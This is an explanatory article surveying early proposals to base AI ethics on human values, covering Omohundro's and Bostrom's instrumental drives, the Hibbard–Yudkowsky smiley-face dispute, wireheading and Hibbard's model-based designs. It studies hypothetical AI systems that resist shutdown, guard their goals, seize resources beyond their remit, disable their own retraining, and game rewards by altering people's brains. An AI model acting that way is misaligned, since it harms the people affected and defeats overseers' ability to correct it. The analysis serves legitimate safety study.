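# Early proposals to base AI ethics on human values: Hibbard, Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Waser, and Muehlhauser and Helm

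## What the proposals are and the ideas they rest on

Between 2001 and 2014, six writers on artificial intelligence (AI) proposed, in quite different forms, that a machine more capable than people would be safe if its goals came from what people value. They were Bill Hibbard, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ben Goertzel, Mark Waser, and Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who wrote together. These writers were responding to a problem with giving machines orders. An employee told to raise profits assumes that murder and theft are out of bounds, but a machine that only searches for the most effective way to carry out the order gives no weight to any human concern the order leaves out.

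Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a corporation called Omniscience, whose AI talks to everyone through a personal electronic companion and builds a model of society too complex for any human to follow. The chief executive cannot give detailed instructions about a model she does not understand, so she tells the AI to maximise profits. The AI will avoid crimes that bring costly legal penalties, but if it finds a way to escape the penalties, the instruction gives it no reason to avoid the crimes. If she adds that it must not harm anyone, the AI needs to know whether driving a hard bargain, lobbying the government or selling people things they don't need counts as harm. It can also point out that generosity to everybody would bankrupt the firm and harm the shareholders.

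A machine whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible may take apart our infrastructure and our bodies and use the matter to build more circuits. If it faces a stronger chess machine, it may conclude that destroying its opponent is the surest way not to lose.

### Utility and expected utility

To state the problem exactly, these writers borrow from economics. A **utility function** is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that a higher number means a more preferred outcome. Since an action can usually turn out in several ways, the machine compares actions by their **expected utility**, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If an action leads to outcomes *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its expected utility is

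*p*₁*u*(*A*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*A*₂) + …

Hibbard works through an example in which a robot police officer sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim. The hitman and the victim may each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes. Hibbard's table leaves out two of them, which have probability zero whatever the robot does.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability if the robot shoots | Utility × probability | Probability if it does not | Utility × probability |
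|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitman dead, victim unhurt | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.560 | 0 | 0 |
| Hitman wounded, victim dead | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Hitman wounded, victim wounded | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Hitman wounded, victim unhurt | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.162 | 0 | 0 |
| Hitman unhurt, victim dead | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Hitman unhurt, victim wounded | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
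| Both unhurt | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| **Expected utility** | | | **0.764** | | **0.36** |

Shooting scores 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots. The choice depends on the numbers in the utility column. In Hibbard's version, saving the victim from death adds 0.8 and sparing the hitman adds 0.2, so the victim's fate carries four times the weight. If the two weights were exchanged and the probabilities stayed the same, shooting would score 0.341 and holding fire 0.84, and the robot would hold fire. The table also leaves out bystanders, so a bullet that killed the hitman and a passer-by would earn the same 0.8 as one that killed only the hitman. This is the profit-maximiser's fault on a smaller scale.

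It is not obvious that anything as untidy as human values will fit into a column of numbers. Hibbard relies here on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences among lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Some utility function reproduces an agent's preferences, in the sense that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, exactly when those preferences meet four conditions:

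- Completeness: of any two lotteries the agent prefers one, or rates them equal.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes *M* at least as well as *L*, and *L* at least as well as *K*, likes *M* at least as well as *K*.
- Continuity: given a bad, a middling and a good lottery, some mixture of the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as the middling one.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference.

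In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009) illustrates what goes wrong when preferences aren't transitive. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without ending up any better off.

Hibbard concludes that a utility function can express any ethical system that can rank possible histories completely and transitively. This includes rule-based ethics, since the function can lower a history's score according to the number and severity of the rules the agent breaks in it. But in his 2012 conference paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard admits that human values do not meet the theorem's conditions.

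### Actions chosen as means

The robot officer makes one decision. An agent that acts over and over must also consider where each action leaves it, and Hibbard writes this into the agent's definition. Let *h* be the history of everything the agent has done and observed so far. The value of that history is

*v*(*h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ · max *v*(*ha*)

where *u*(*h*) is the utility of the present situation, *v*(*ha*) is the value the agent expects if it takes action *a* next, "max" picks the best available action, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for somewhat less than utility now. To work out *v*(*ha*) the agent needs an **environment model**, its learned account of how the world works, which supplies the probability of each thing it might observe after acting.

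The second term of the equation causes the trouble. An action that adds nothing to present utility can still be the best choice because of what it makes possible later. This is an **instrumental action**, one chosen as a means to an end. Suppose a chess machine has time for ten games and a 60 per cent chance of winning each. If it plays all ten, it will win six on average. If it spends the first game's time seizing extra processors, and these raise its chances to 90 per cent, it will win an average of 8.1 of the remaining nine. So it seizes the processors, although its utility function counts only wins. It would do the same if the processors were running a hospital, because the calculation leaves out any harm to the hospital.

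Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, considers what means such a machine would use. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens with the example of a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he writes, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

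The talk explains each drive using the same robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so its utility function gives that outcome a very low score, and the robot will act to prevent it. A better algorithm would help in every later game, which makes self-improvement unusually valuable. A change to its utility function would turn all its later behaviour to some other purpose, as if an arsonist had given a lover of books the goal of burning them, so the robot guards the function it has. Space, time, energy and matter help with nearly any goal, so the robot will also seek resources. The drives can lead to harmless behaviour. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, describes the robot looking for money to buy chess books and hire tutors. There are also exceptions to the drives. For example, an agent might gain by adding a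 taste for retribution to its utility function and letting its rivals know, since the threat would deter them.

Omohundro thinks barriers would not stop such a system from improving itself. If engineers denied it access to its own code, or built in a revulsion against changing it, the system would look for a way around the restriction, perhaps by building a second machine to do what it could not do itself. If he is right, the place to intervene is the utility function, and he ends his talk by recommending that designers include human values along with intelligence.

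*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a sceptical blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, interprets Omohundro as describing AIs of the kind we already have. His abstract makes a weaker claim. Omohundro's argument requires a machine that can foresee how its actions will affect itself and the wider world. An ordinary chess program considers only legal moves, so it could not come up with the idea of stealing a computer.

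Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its more general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so one cannot count on a machine becoming kinder as it becomes more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology, and more resources.

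His example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It isn't hostile to people, but it would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself and its goal. Humans are physical resources and might also be threats. The machine will cooperate with them while that yields the most decimals, but will stop as soon as it expects more decimals from a world without them. A modest goal may not help much. An agent whose aim is to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep gathering resources to recheck the count, so long as nothing else served its goal better.

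Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that one without the technology to exploit new resources easily may not bother to collect them. These arguments concern idealised agents, and the papers offer no experimental evidence for them. Häggström (2018) later looked for weaknesses in the theory from four angles in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*.

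Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may sometimes resist. People have no drive to fill in tax returns, for example, though doing so serves many of their ends. Hibbard rejects "goal" as well. An agent in his framework has a utility function, an environment model and actions, and no other source of motivation, so he speaks of **unintended instrumental actions**, meaning ones the designers did not intend. His wording matters for the proposals because good values would have to overcome the pursuit of resources if it were a drive. If it is merely an action, the agent takes it only when it raises expected utility, and a utility function that penalizes it enough will prevent it. Suppose the chess machine's utility function subtracts five wins' worth of utility for robbing a hospital of its processors. Robbery then scores 3.1 and honest play scores six,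 so the machine keeps playing honestly.

### Hibbard's grouping

In his 2012 paper, Hibbard names four works that suggest giving machines human values, so that an act such as taking resources from people would go against the machine's own motivation: Yudkowsky's of 2004, his own of 2008, Waser's of 2010, and Muehlhauser and Helm's of 2012. He lists eight in his book, first released in 2014, adding his own 2001 article, Goertzel's 2004 essay, and two more papers by Waser, from 2011 and 2014. According to the book, all eight take it for granted that a machine given human values "will not choose unintended instrumental actions that humans dislike".

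The earliest of the eight is "Super-intelligent machines", a 2001 article in which Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness and treat it as their reward. In 2004 Yudkowsky, whom Hibbard places at the forefront of those warning about machines that follow instructions too literally, proposed coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and had thought longer. In the same year Goertzel, who later co-edited the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, wrote an essay on "universal ethics" and the foundations of compassion. Hibbard returned to the subject in 2008 with "The technology of mind and a new social contract". Waser wrote three papers for the artificial general intelligence conferences, published in 2010, 2011 and 2014,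 the last of which draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of morality. In "The singularity and machine ethics", published in a 2012 collection, Muehlhauser and Helm surveyed research in psychology and concluded that people cannot accurately write down their own values.

The grouping is Hibbard's, and the authors might not all have accepted it. Three of the eight works, those of 2001 and 2004, came out before Omohundro's paper, so any assumptions they made about instrumental actions were not in his terms. Goertzel's title refers to a universal ethics, which may not be the same as a human one. Waser's 2011 paper calls its approach "simpler, safer, and wiser" than "friendly AI", a phrase that appears in the title of Yudkowsky's 2001 work, *Creating Friendly AI*. Hibbard also changed how he grouped the works. His 2012 paper cites the 2001 article, Goertzel's essay and Waser's 2011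 paper only in a general list of writing on the ethical design of AI, alongside Omohundro's paper. He later placed them with the proposals based on human values in the book.

These authors disagree with one another and with their critics on three questions. The first is whether their shared assumption is true, since people who have human values do take other people's resources. The second is whether a machine can learn human values accurately enough, since errors might lead to harm. Hibbard points out that learning human values takes a powerful AI, which is safe only if it already has those values. The third is whose values should count. A powerful machine that served one person's values would make that person a dictator, but combining many people's values means adding up their utilities, and Hibbard concedes that there is no rigorous basis for doing so.

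## Hibbard's first proposal: machines rewarded by human happiness

Hibbard (2001) made his first proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for *Computer Graphics*, a periodical of the computing society ACM SIGGRAPH. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had recently given a popular talk at the society's conference, expected intelligent machines in about 30 years. Hibbard thought they would take about a century. He pictured a machine that talks with billions of people at once and knows them intimately. He thought people would understand its mind about as well as pets understand ours, so any safeguard would have to work even though nobody could follow the machine's reasoning.

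### The design of 2001

The best-known safeguard was Isaac Asimov's 1942 Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless an order conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement. He did not want to face "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He also pointed to expert systems, in which programmers had tried to build intelligence out of written rules. In his opinion, this hadn't worked.

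So he turned from rules to motives. Animals learn by reinforcement: they repeat behaviour that brings food and avoid behaviour that brings pain. A learning machine also needs something to count as good or bad, and its designers can choose what that is. Hibbard wanted them to choose human happiness, so that the machine's basic emotion would be unconditional love for all humans. The design has four steps:

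1. Engineers train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. They fix the result permanently in a more intelligent machine as its innate values. Human happiness then reinforces whatever the machine has just done, and unhappiness discourages it.
3. The machine learns to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and its predictions also serve as values.
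4. It learns to predict measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth, and these count too.

The recogniser acts as a utility function. It cannot observe happiness directly, so it relies on a **proxy**, a measurable stand-in for what people value, such as a smile.

Hibbard proposed giving the machine no values that served its own interests. He argued that such values would sometimes conflict with ours, and that we could not sort out the consequences because we could not understand the machine's thoughts. He applied this even to affection, since a machine that wanted to be near the people it loved might force its company on people who would rather be alone. He suggested rewarding it when people want to be with it, so that it would attract company without imposing itself. Designers should not have it pursue its own happiness either, so people would have to take responsibility for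 its happiness.

Without self-interest among its values, the machine can still protect itself as a means to its goal. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it could not make people happy afterwards.

Hibbard later listed this column among the proposals to base AI on human values, but the machine in it is supposed to value people's happiness without sharing their motives. He called people "xenophobic and genocidal" and thought it would be dangerous to give them superintelligence by moving their minds into machines, unless the new brains had the same built-in love for everyone. Because the machine would not share human motives, Hibbard can answer the objection that people with human values rob one another, but only if happiness is safe to maximise.

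Hibbard himself recognised the danger that a machine maximising average happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die. For example, if three people score 9, 7 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, their average is 6, but if the third dies, the average rises to 8. In 2001 Hibbard proposed that the machine should instead love people as a mother loves her children, valuing each one and putting her effort where the need is greatest, but he did not say how to turn this analogy into a rule.

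### Changes up to 2008

The column summarises a draft of a book with the same title, which Kluwer published in 2002. Hibbard's outline of a talk on *Super-Intelligent Machines* follows the same course, from Asimov's laws through love to the absence of self-interest, and adds more on brains and learning. Hibbard changed the design in a 2004 conference paper, which he quotes at length in *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), an email to several discussion lists. He now thought a fixed recogniser was unsafe, because intelligent machines would change the world in which it had learned. In the new design, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises. A second set learns how to act, and its actions are reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognises.

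Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, put the idea in political terms. Society would allow a machine or an enhanced human to have intelligence far above the human level only if it valued the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. Hibbard considered writing a formula for well-being but decided against it because he thought letting people express their own well-being respects their freedom more.

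Hibbard replaced momentary pleasure with life satisfaction and wanted the machine to give great weight to the future. The discount factor γ sets that weight. For example, a treat might give someone 10 units of happiness now but reduce their happiness by one unit in each of the next 20 years. With γ at 0.5, the treat's total value is about +9, so the machine provides it. With γ at 0.95, the later losses add up to about 12, which brings the total to about −2, so the machine does not provide it.

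The paper also added the rule missing from the column, under which the machine counts a dead person as maximally unhappy. In the example above, the third person's death now makes the scores 9, 7 and 0, and the average drops from 6 to 5.3. The machine can therefore never rate a death as better than continued life, even for someone in great pain who wants to die, a drawback that Hibbard does not discuss. The machine also gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it will concentrate on people who are badly off and a majority cannot gain from oppressing a minority.

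Hibbard also added a rule about resources, because a machine that values accurate predictions might take computing power from others to improve them. The machine may expand only when it predicts that the greater accuracy will bring a net increase in other people's happiness. This rule is an early version of the assumption he later found in all these proposals, that concern for people will limit the pursuit of resources. Because the rule requires only a net increase, the machine may still take resources from a few people if others gain enough.

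### The dispute over smiling faces

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection, Yudkowsky (2008) used the 2001 column as an example of technical failure, in which a program does exactly what its code specifies but not what its author expected. If engineers trained a neural network (a program that adjusts itself to fit examples) to separate smiling human faces from frowning ones, it might put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same class as a smiling person. A superintelligence with that network as its source of value might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces. The fault would not show during development, when the machine was too weak to make them.

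Hibbard saw a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter in 2006 and objected before it was published. In his email, he argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than a human and would not be fooled by tiny pictures. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a person.

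Yudkowsky (2006) replied in the same email thread that the machine is its code, so it does not review that code and reject it if the result seems foolish. While the machine is young, it cannot make molecular faces, so its trainers never get to mark one as wrong. By the time it can, there are so many faces that they outweigh the trainers' frowns.

In his essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky agrees that a superintelligence could tell a smiley-face from a smiling person. That takes no intelligence, because a simple comparison will show that the two images contain different pixels. But to classify the images, the machine must decide which differences matter, and the images do not determine which ones do.

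For example, a black-and-white picture of four pixels can take 16 forms. A concept sorts each form into "smile" or "not a smile", so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible concepts. If a trainer labels ten of the forms, 64 concepts still fit every label but differ on the other six forms. Yudkowsky's own example is a picture 256 pixels on each side, for which the number of possible concepts is too large to write out. How the machine classifies unlabelled pictures depends on how it generalises, which its designers may not understand.

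He illustrates this with a well-known story that he could not trace to a source and that may be a fable. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then classified another 100 photographs without a mistake, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The second 100 photographs had the same defect, so testing the network on them could not reveal the problem.

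Someone training a machine to recognise happiness is in a similar position. The training examples might include smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but the machine later encounters galaxies, nanoscale factories and molecular smiley-faces. The examples fit both a concept that includes the molecular faces and one that excludes them. Yudkowsky says Hibbard finds the right choice obvious because he is consulting his own wishes. If Hibbard were doing a different task, such as sorting paintings, he might readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint.

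Hibbard had already made his strongest reply in the last message of the email exchange (Hibbard, 2006). He pointed out that people constantly depend on agreeing about how to classify things, and that this is how we know what others mean. He argued that if a sufficiently intelligent machine is rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications, it will learn to classify as they do. It will still face ambiguous cases, but people clearly agree that a molecular smiley-face is not a human being.

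This answers the charge that he was relying on intelligence alone, since the machine now has a reason to adopt the human concept. But the machine must also recognise agreement. Yudkowsky (2006) had raised this problem against the 2004 design in his message of 12 June, imagining tiny loudspeakers that chirp approval instead of tiny smiling faces. The design is vulnerable because the people who correct the recogniser are those it already recognises as people, so if it mistakes a doll for a person, it will count the doll's input on whether dolls are people.

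There is also not always a consensus to learn from. Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose life support became the subject of a moral dispute. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody in ancient Greece had faced the question. A powerful machine would create many such cases.

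### Why a maximiser goes to extremes

Hibbard had a fair complaint about the smiley-faces, because his recogniser was supposed to attend to voices and body language as well as faces, and a flat picture has neither. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, avoids this difficulty in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) by replacing the pictures with cheap animatronics, moving figures that mimic happy people. He also explains why the machine would choose them over real people.

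He asks the reader to describe each possible outcome by three quantities: the number of human-shaped objects that seem happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. In ordinary life these quantities are linked, because nearly everything that looks like a happy person is a person, at most about two metres tall. Hibbard's measure rewards only the number, so a machine could choose whatever size and moral worth help to raise it. The machine could make the most figures by making them as small as possible while still imitating happiness, and such figures would have little moral worth.

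Suppose the machine has a tonne of matter, enough for about 14 people of 70 kilograms or a million dolls of one gram. If each happy figure is worth one point, the people are worth 14 points and the dolls a million. Even if a much better recogniser gives each doll only a thousandth of a point, the dolls are still worth 1,000. A recogniser that is nearly always right about everyday faces may therefore be useless to a machine that searches for the recogniser's mistakes.

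Soares compares this with linear programming, the mathematics of maximising a weighted sum within fixed limits, in which the best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. This is only an analogy for other kinds of goals, because the best outcome may lie somewhere in the middle if each extra unit of something is worth less than the last. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says only that an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Soares's one real case is an algorithm that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002. It was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit, but it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby machines, a possibility its designers had not considered.

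Hibbard's later rules do not remove the problem. In an email of 7 June, Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky to test a stronger version of the proposal, in which the machine might average people's happiness so that it gains nothing from merely increasing the number of people. The machine can still raise the average by adding enough perfectly happy dolls and counting them as people. Continual relearning should correct that mistake, but in Soares's example, a machine already gives animatronics a high score and foresees that more training would lower it. The training is harmful by the machine's present values, so the machine may remove the part of itself that learns.

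Soares objects that if designers forbid each bad plan as they think of it, a machine rewarded by human happiness will still be searching for outcomes they would hate, and they cannot be sure of having blocked them all. If they require the happy people to be real, the machine may drug those people, and if they ban drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly.

### Hibbard's retraction

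Hibbard gave up the 2001 design in stages. In emails of June 2006 he rejected the fixed recogniser. He was not certain that it would lead to disaster, since a superintelligence might see that people would be happier if it improved its own recogniser. He kept long-term human happiness as the basic value, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column.

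In 2012, as Soares notes, Hibbard acknowledged that the proposal was flawed. He said the machine may alter people so that they express happiness. This differs from confusing people with smiley-faces or dolls, because it does not depend on any error by the recogniser. Near the end of his essay, Yudkowsky had similarly argued that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies. Hibbard's first defence, making the recogniser more accurate, cannot prevent this. He moved to a design that learns each person's values from a model of the world.

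### Would a machine that understands people do this?

Two years later Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, defended the proposal in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He sides with Hibbard on the smiley-faces and extends the argument to plans for altering people. He criticises, among other things, Muehlhauser's suggestion that a machine programmed to maximise happiness might rewire human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says we would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and he sees no reason to call a machine superintelligent for proposing the same thing.

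Loosemore finds that such stories rest on an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The imagined machine treats its conclusions as beyond question, even when its programmers object. Yet any intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it must often cut its reasoning short. Loosemore thinks it could not know this and also accept the doctrine. It would notice the contradiction and probably make itself safer.

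He also doubts that anyone will build general intelligence around explicit goals and a utility function, as these stories require. He prefers systems in which many weak constraints act at once, so that no single goal can override the context. He counts about seven billion human beings as working examples of such systems, and says there are no working examples of general intelligence built around a utility function.

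The usual reply is that understanding a goal differs from having it. Soares gives the example of contraception. People know that sex evolved for reproduction, but this knowledge gives them no reason to stop using contraceptives. Similarly, a machine could understand that its designers meant real happiness and keep maximising the expressions they rewarded it for.

The reply rebuts Loosemore's main argument. A machine that knows it can make mistakes will check whether its plan really produces the most smiles, but it has no reason to check whether smiles were the right goal unless its designers' intentions already matter to it. In Loosemore's argument, the programmers tell the machine that acting against their intentions is an example of faulty reasoning. By the machine's own standard it isn't, so the machine has no contradiction to discover.

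His point about checking is harder to dismiss. A designer could add code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky considered this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his paper, Loosemore asks why the machine would not have to consult the programmers first. If the machine must get approval before carrying out any plan, rather than treat approval as another quantity to maximise, the warning is much weaker. The designers must still get the machine to recognise free and informed approval, which is at least as hard to define as happiness.

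In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel returns to Hibbard's 2002 book and the dispute over smiley-faces. He accepts Hibbard and Loosemore's objection that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. But he regards badly specified values as a real problem, and cites reward hacking, in which a machine finds a way to earn its reward without doing what its designers intended. People do the same when a measure becomes a target, as when teachers prepare pupils for a test at the expense of understanding. Heylighen concludes that nobody can write a complete utility function for the real world, because too many variables affect one another.

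He is more hopeful about large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, because in his view they absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they learn from. That supports Hibbard's prediction that machines could learn to classify as people do. It gives less support to his 2001 design, in which a separate recogniser determines the reward and the machine can use its wider knowledge of people to pursue whatever that recogniser scores highly.

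## Hibbard's second proposal: learning each person's values from a model of the world

In his 2012 paper, Hibbard replaces the separate recogniser of happiness from his 2001 design with a detailed model of the world, which the machine learns and which includes a model of each person. The machine calculates the utility of a possible future from the modelled people's ratings of it. To avoid needing a safe machine in order to build one, Hibbard divides the work between two agents. A learning agent builds the model without taking part in events, and an acting agent takes over when the model is good enough.

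### Learning without acting

The learning agent looks for a computer program that behaves like the world. Its evidence is a history *h*₀, a record of actions and of what the agent observed after each one. The candidate models are programs that may use random numbers, and the agent chooses

λ(*h*₀) = the program *q* for which *P*(*h*₀ | *q*) · ρ(*q*) is greatest

Here *P*(*h*₀ | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce the recorded observations in response to the recorded actions, and ρ(*q*) is the probability the agent gives *q* before seeing any evidence. Hibbard sets ρ(*q*) at 4 to the power −|*q*|, where |*q*| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit divides this probability by four. By Bayes' theorem, the selected program is the most probable explanation of the history.

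For example, suppose the observations are 1, 0, 1. A program that produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 would generate them with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that stores the list 1, 0, 1 generates them with probability 1, which is about 7.8 times as high. If the second program is one bit longer, the agent chooses it, because the penalty for the extra length is a factor of 4. If it is two bits longer, the penalty is a factor of 16, and the agent chooses the first program. The penalty for storing a long history as a list is very large, so the agent prefers programs that capture regularities.

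The stored list also guarantees that the search ends. If the list takes *n* bits, it scores 4 to the power −*n*, and any longer program scores lower, so the agent only has to try programs of up to *n* bits. A computer can therefore carry out Hibbard's method, unlike the theory he started from, Marcus Hutter's universal AI, which weighs every program consistent with the history. The method is still far from practical, because the work grows exponentially with the length of the history.

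The learning agent needs a history that includes actions to learn what they lead to, but for safety it must not act. Hibbard instead has a large number of "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" act, independently of the learning agent and of one another. In his book, each surrogate talks with only one person, so that none can build a model of society like the one that made the imagined Omniscience AI dangerous. The learning agent observes people interacting with their surrogates, each other and physical objects. It reports its model after a period set by its designers.

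Hibbard proves that this agent will report the model accurately and take no unintended instrumental action. He treats *P*(*h*₀ | *q*) · ρ(*q*) as the agent's implicit utility function and the report as its only action, and argues as follows:

1. The agent's score depends only on the history and on the program it picks.
2. The history is complete before the agent computes its answer, so the report cannot change it.
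3. A false report therefore cannot raise the score. The agent can maximise it only by finding and reporting the best program.
4. The history may contain enough information to work out how people will use the model, but the agent makes no predictions, so it cannot choose its report for the sake of the effects.

Hibbard admits that the result may seem obvious. It holds for the agent as he defines it, but it doesn't cover the surrogates, which take all the actions. Before any machine has learned human values, every person must have a human-level AI to talk to, and all of these AIs must be safe. Their safety has to come from limited ability and isolation, because they cannot yet have the values the project is meant to discover. But the isolation is incomplete, because the people they talk to also talk to each other. Hibbard has replaced the problem of making a superhuman machine safe without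 human values with a smaller problem, making human-level machines safe without them, and he does not say how to solve it.

### Scoring the world instead of the evidence

Unlike the learning agent, the acting agent chooses its actions with Hibbard's value equation, which counts present and future utility, so it needs a utility function. Hibbard gives it a **model-based utility function**, which scores what is probably happening in the world rather than what the agent's sensors report. The difference matters because of self-delusion, or "wireheading". In experiments in the 1950s, rats chose to press a lever that stimulated their brains' reward centres rather than eat. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued in 2011 that a machine built to maximise a reward signal would do much the same. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess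 machine that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the machine is intelligent enough, it will alter its sensors to always report 1 instead of trying to win.

Let *q*₀ be the model that the learning agent reported, and let *h*′ be a possible future history of actions and observations. The same history may fit several accounts of what is going on in the world. Each account is a sequence *z*′ of the model's internal states. The utility of the history is

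*u*(*h*′) = Σ *P*(*z*′ | *h*′, *q*₀) · *u*₀(*h*′, *z*′)

where Σ means adding up over every *z*′ that fits, *P*(*z*′ | *h*′, *q*₀) is the probability of that account given the history and the model, and *u*₀(*h*′, *z*′) is the utility if the account is true.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and anything else 0. The chess machine can play honestly, with a 60 per cent chance of winning, or paste a picture of a won game over its camera. If its utility comes from the camera image, pasting scores 1 and honest play scores 0.6, so the machine pastes the picture. With a model-based utility function, the machine takes into account that it pasted the picture, because the history it uses includes its actions as well as its observations. If the model gives a 5 per cent chance that the real board shows a win, pasting scores 0.05 and the machine plays honestly. Hibbard says that Ring and Orseau reached a different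 result because their self-deluding agents had utility functions defined from observations alone.

The acting agent also has a reason to keep its sensors working if the world includes chance events, because better information can increase its utility. It has no such reason in a wholly predictable world once it has learned the rules.

Everitt and Hutter find this defence against wireheading convincing. They compare it to the choice of whether to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies delightful illusions but leaves its user useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would enter, while a utility maximiser would refuse. They object, however, that somebody still has to write *u*₀, and that it must refer to the agent's internal states, which designers may be unable to interpret if the model is a neural network.

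### Asking the modelled people

Hibbard gets around this by questioning the people in the model. Because the surrogates talked with everyone, the model includes how each person responds to questions, and the acting agent can ask its own. Let *R*(*d*, *z*, *z*′) be the rating that person *d*, as they are at the end of the state history *z*, gives to the world at the end of *z*′. In simplified notation, Hibbard's formula is

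*R*(*d*, *z*, *z*′) = Σ *P*(*z*″ | *z*) · *w*(*z*″) ÷ Σ *P*(*z*″ | *z*)

Each *z*″ is one way the conversation might go after *z*, *P*(*z*″ | *z*) is its probability, and *w*(*z*″) is the rating, between 0 and 1, that it ends with. Both sums include only conversations that produce an answer within a time limit. If a modelled woman has a 50 per cent chance of answering 0.8, a 30 per cent chance of answering 0.4 and a 20 per cent chance of not answering, her rating is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.65.

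This differs from asking people to write down their values, because the modelled person judges particular situations, including a huge number that the real person would never think of. The designers also do not need to understand the model, but they do need to trust that it predicts people's answers. Hibbard bases this trust partly on the success of statistical methods in machine translation. For young children and others who cannot judge for themselves, the agent questions the models of their parents or guardians.

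### Why the agent would change people, and the repair

The remaining choice is when the person doing the rating should live. Asking people in the future to rate their own experience, which is *R*(*d*, *z*′, *z*′) in the notation above, brings back the problem that made Hibbard give up his first design. Suppose the agent can either improve a city's hospitals, after which a resident would rate her life at 0.7, or operate on her brain so that she rates everything at 1. It would choose the operation. A more accurate model would not prevent this, because the agent has correctly predicted what she will say afterwards.

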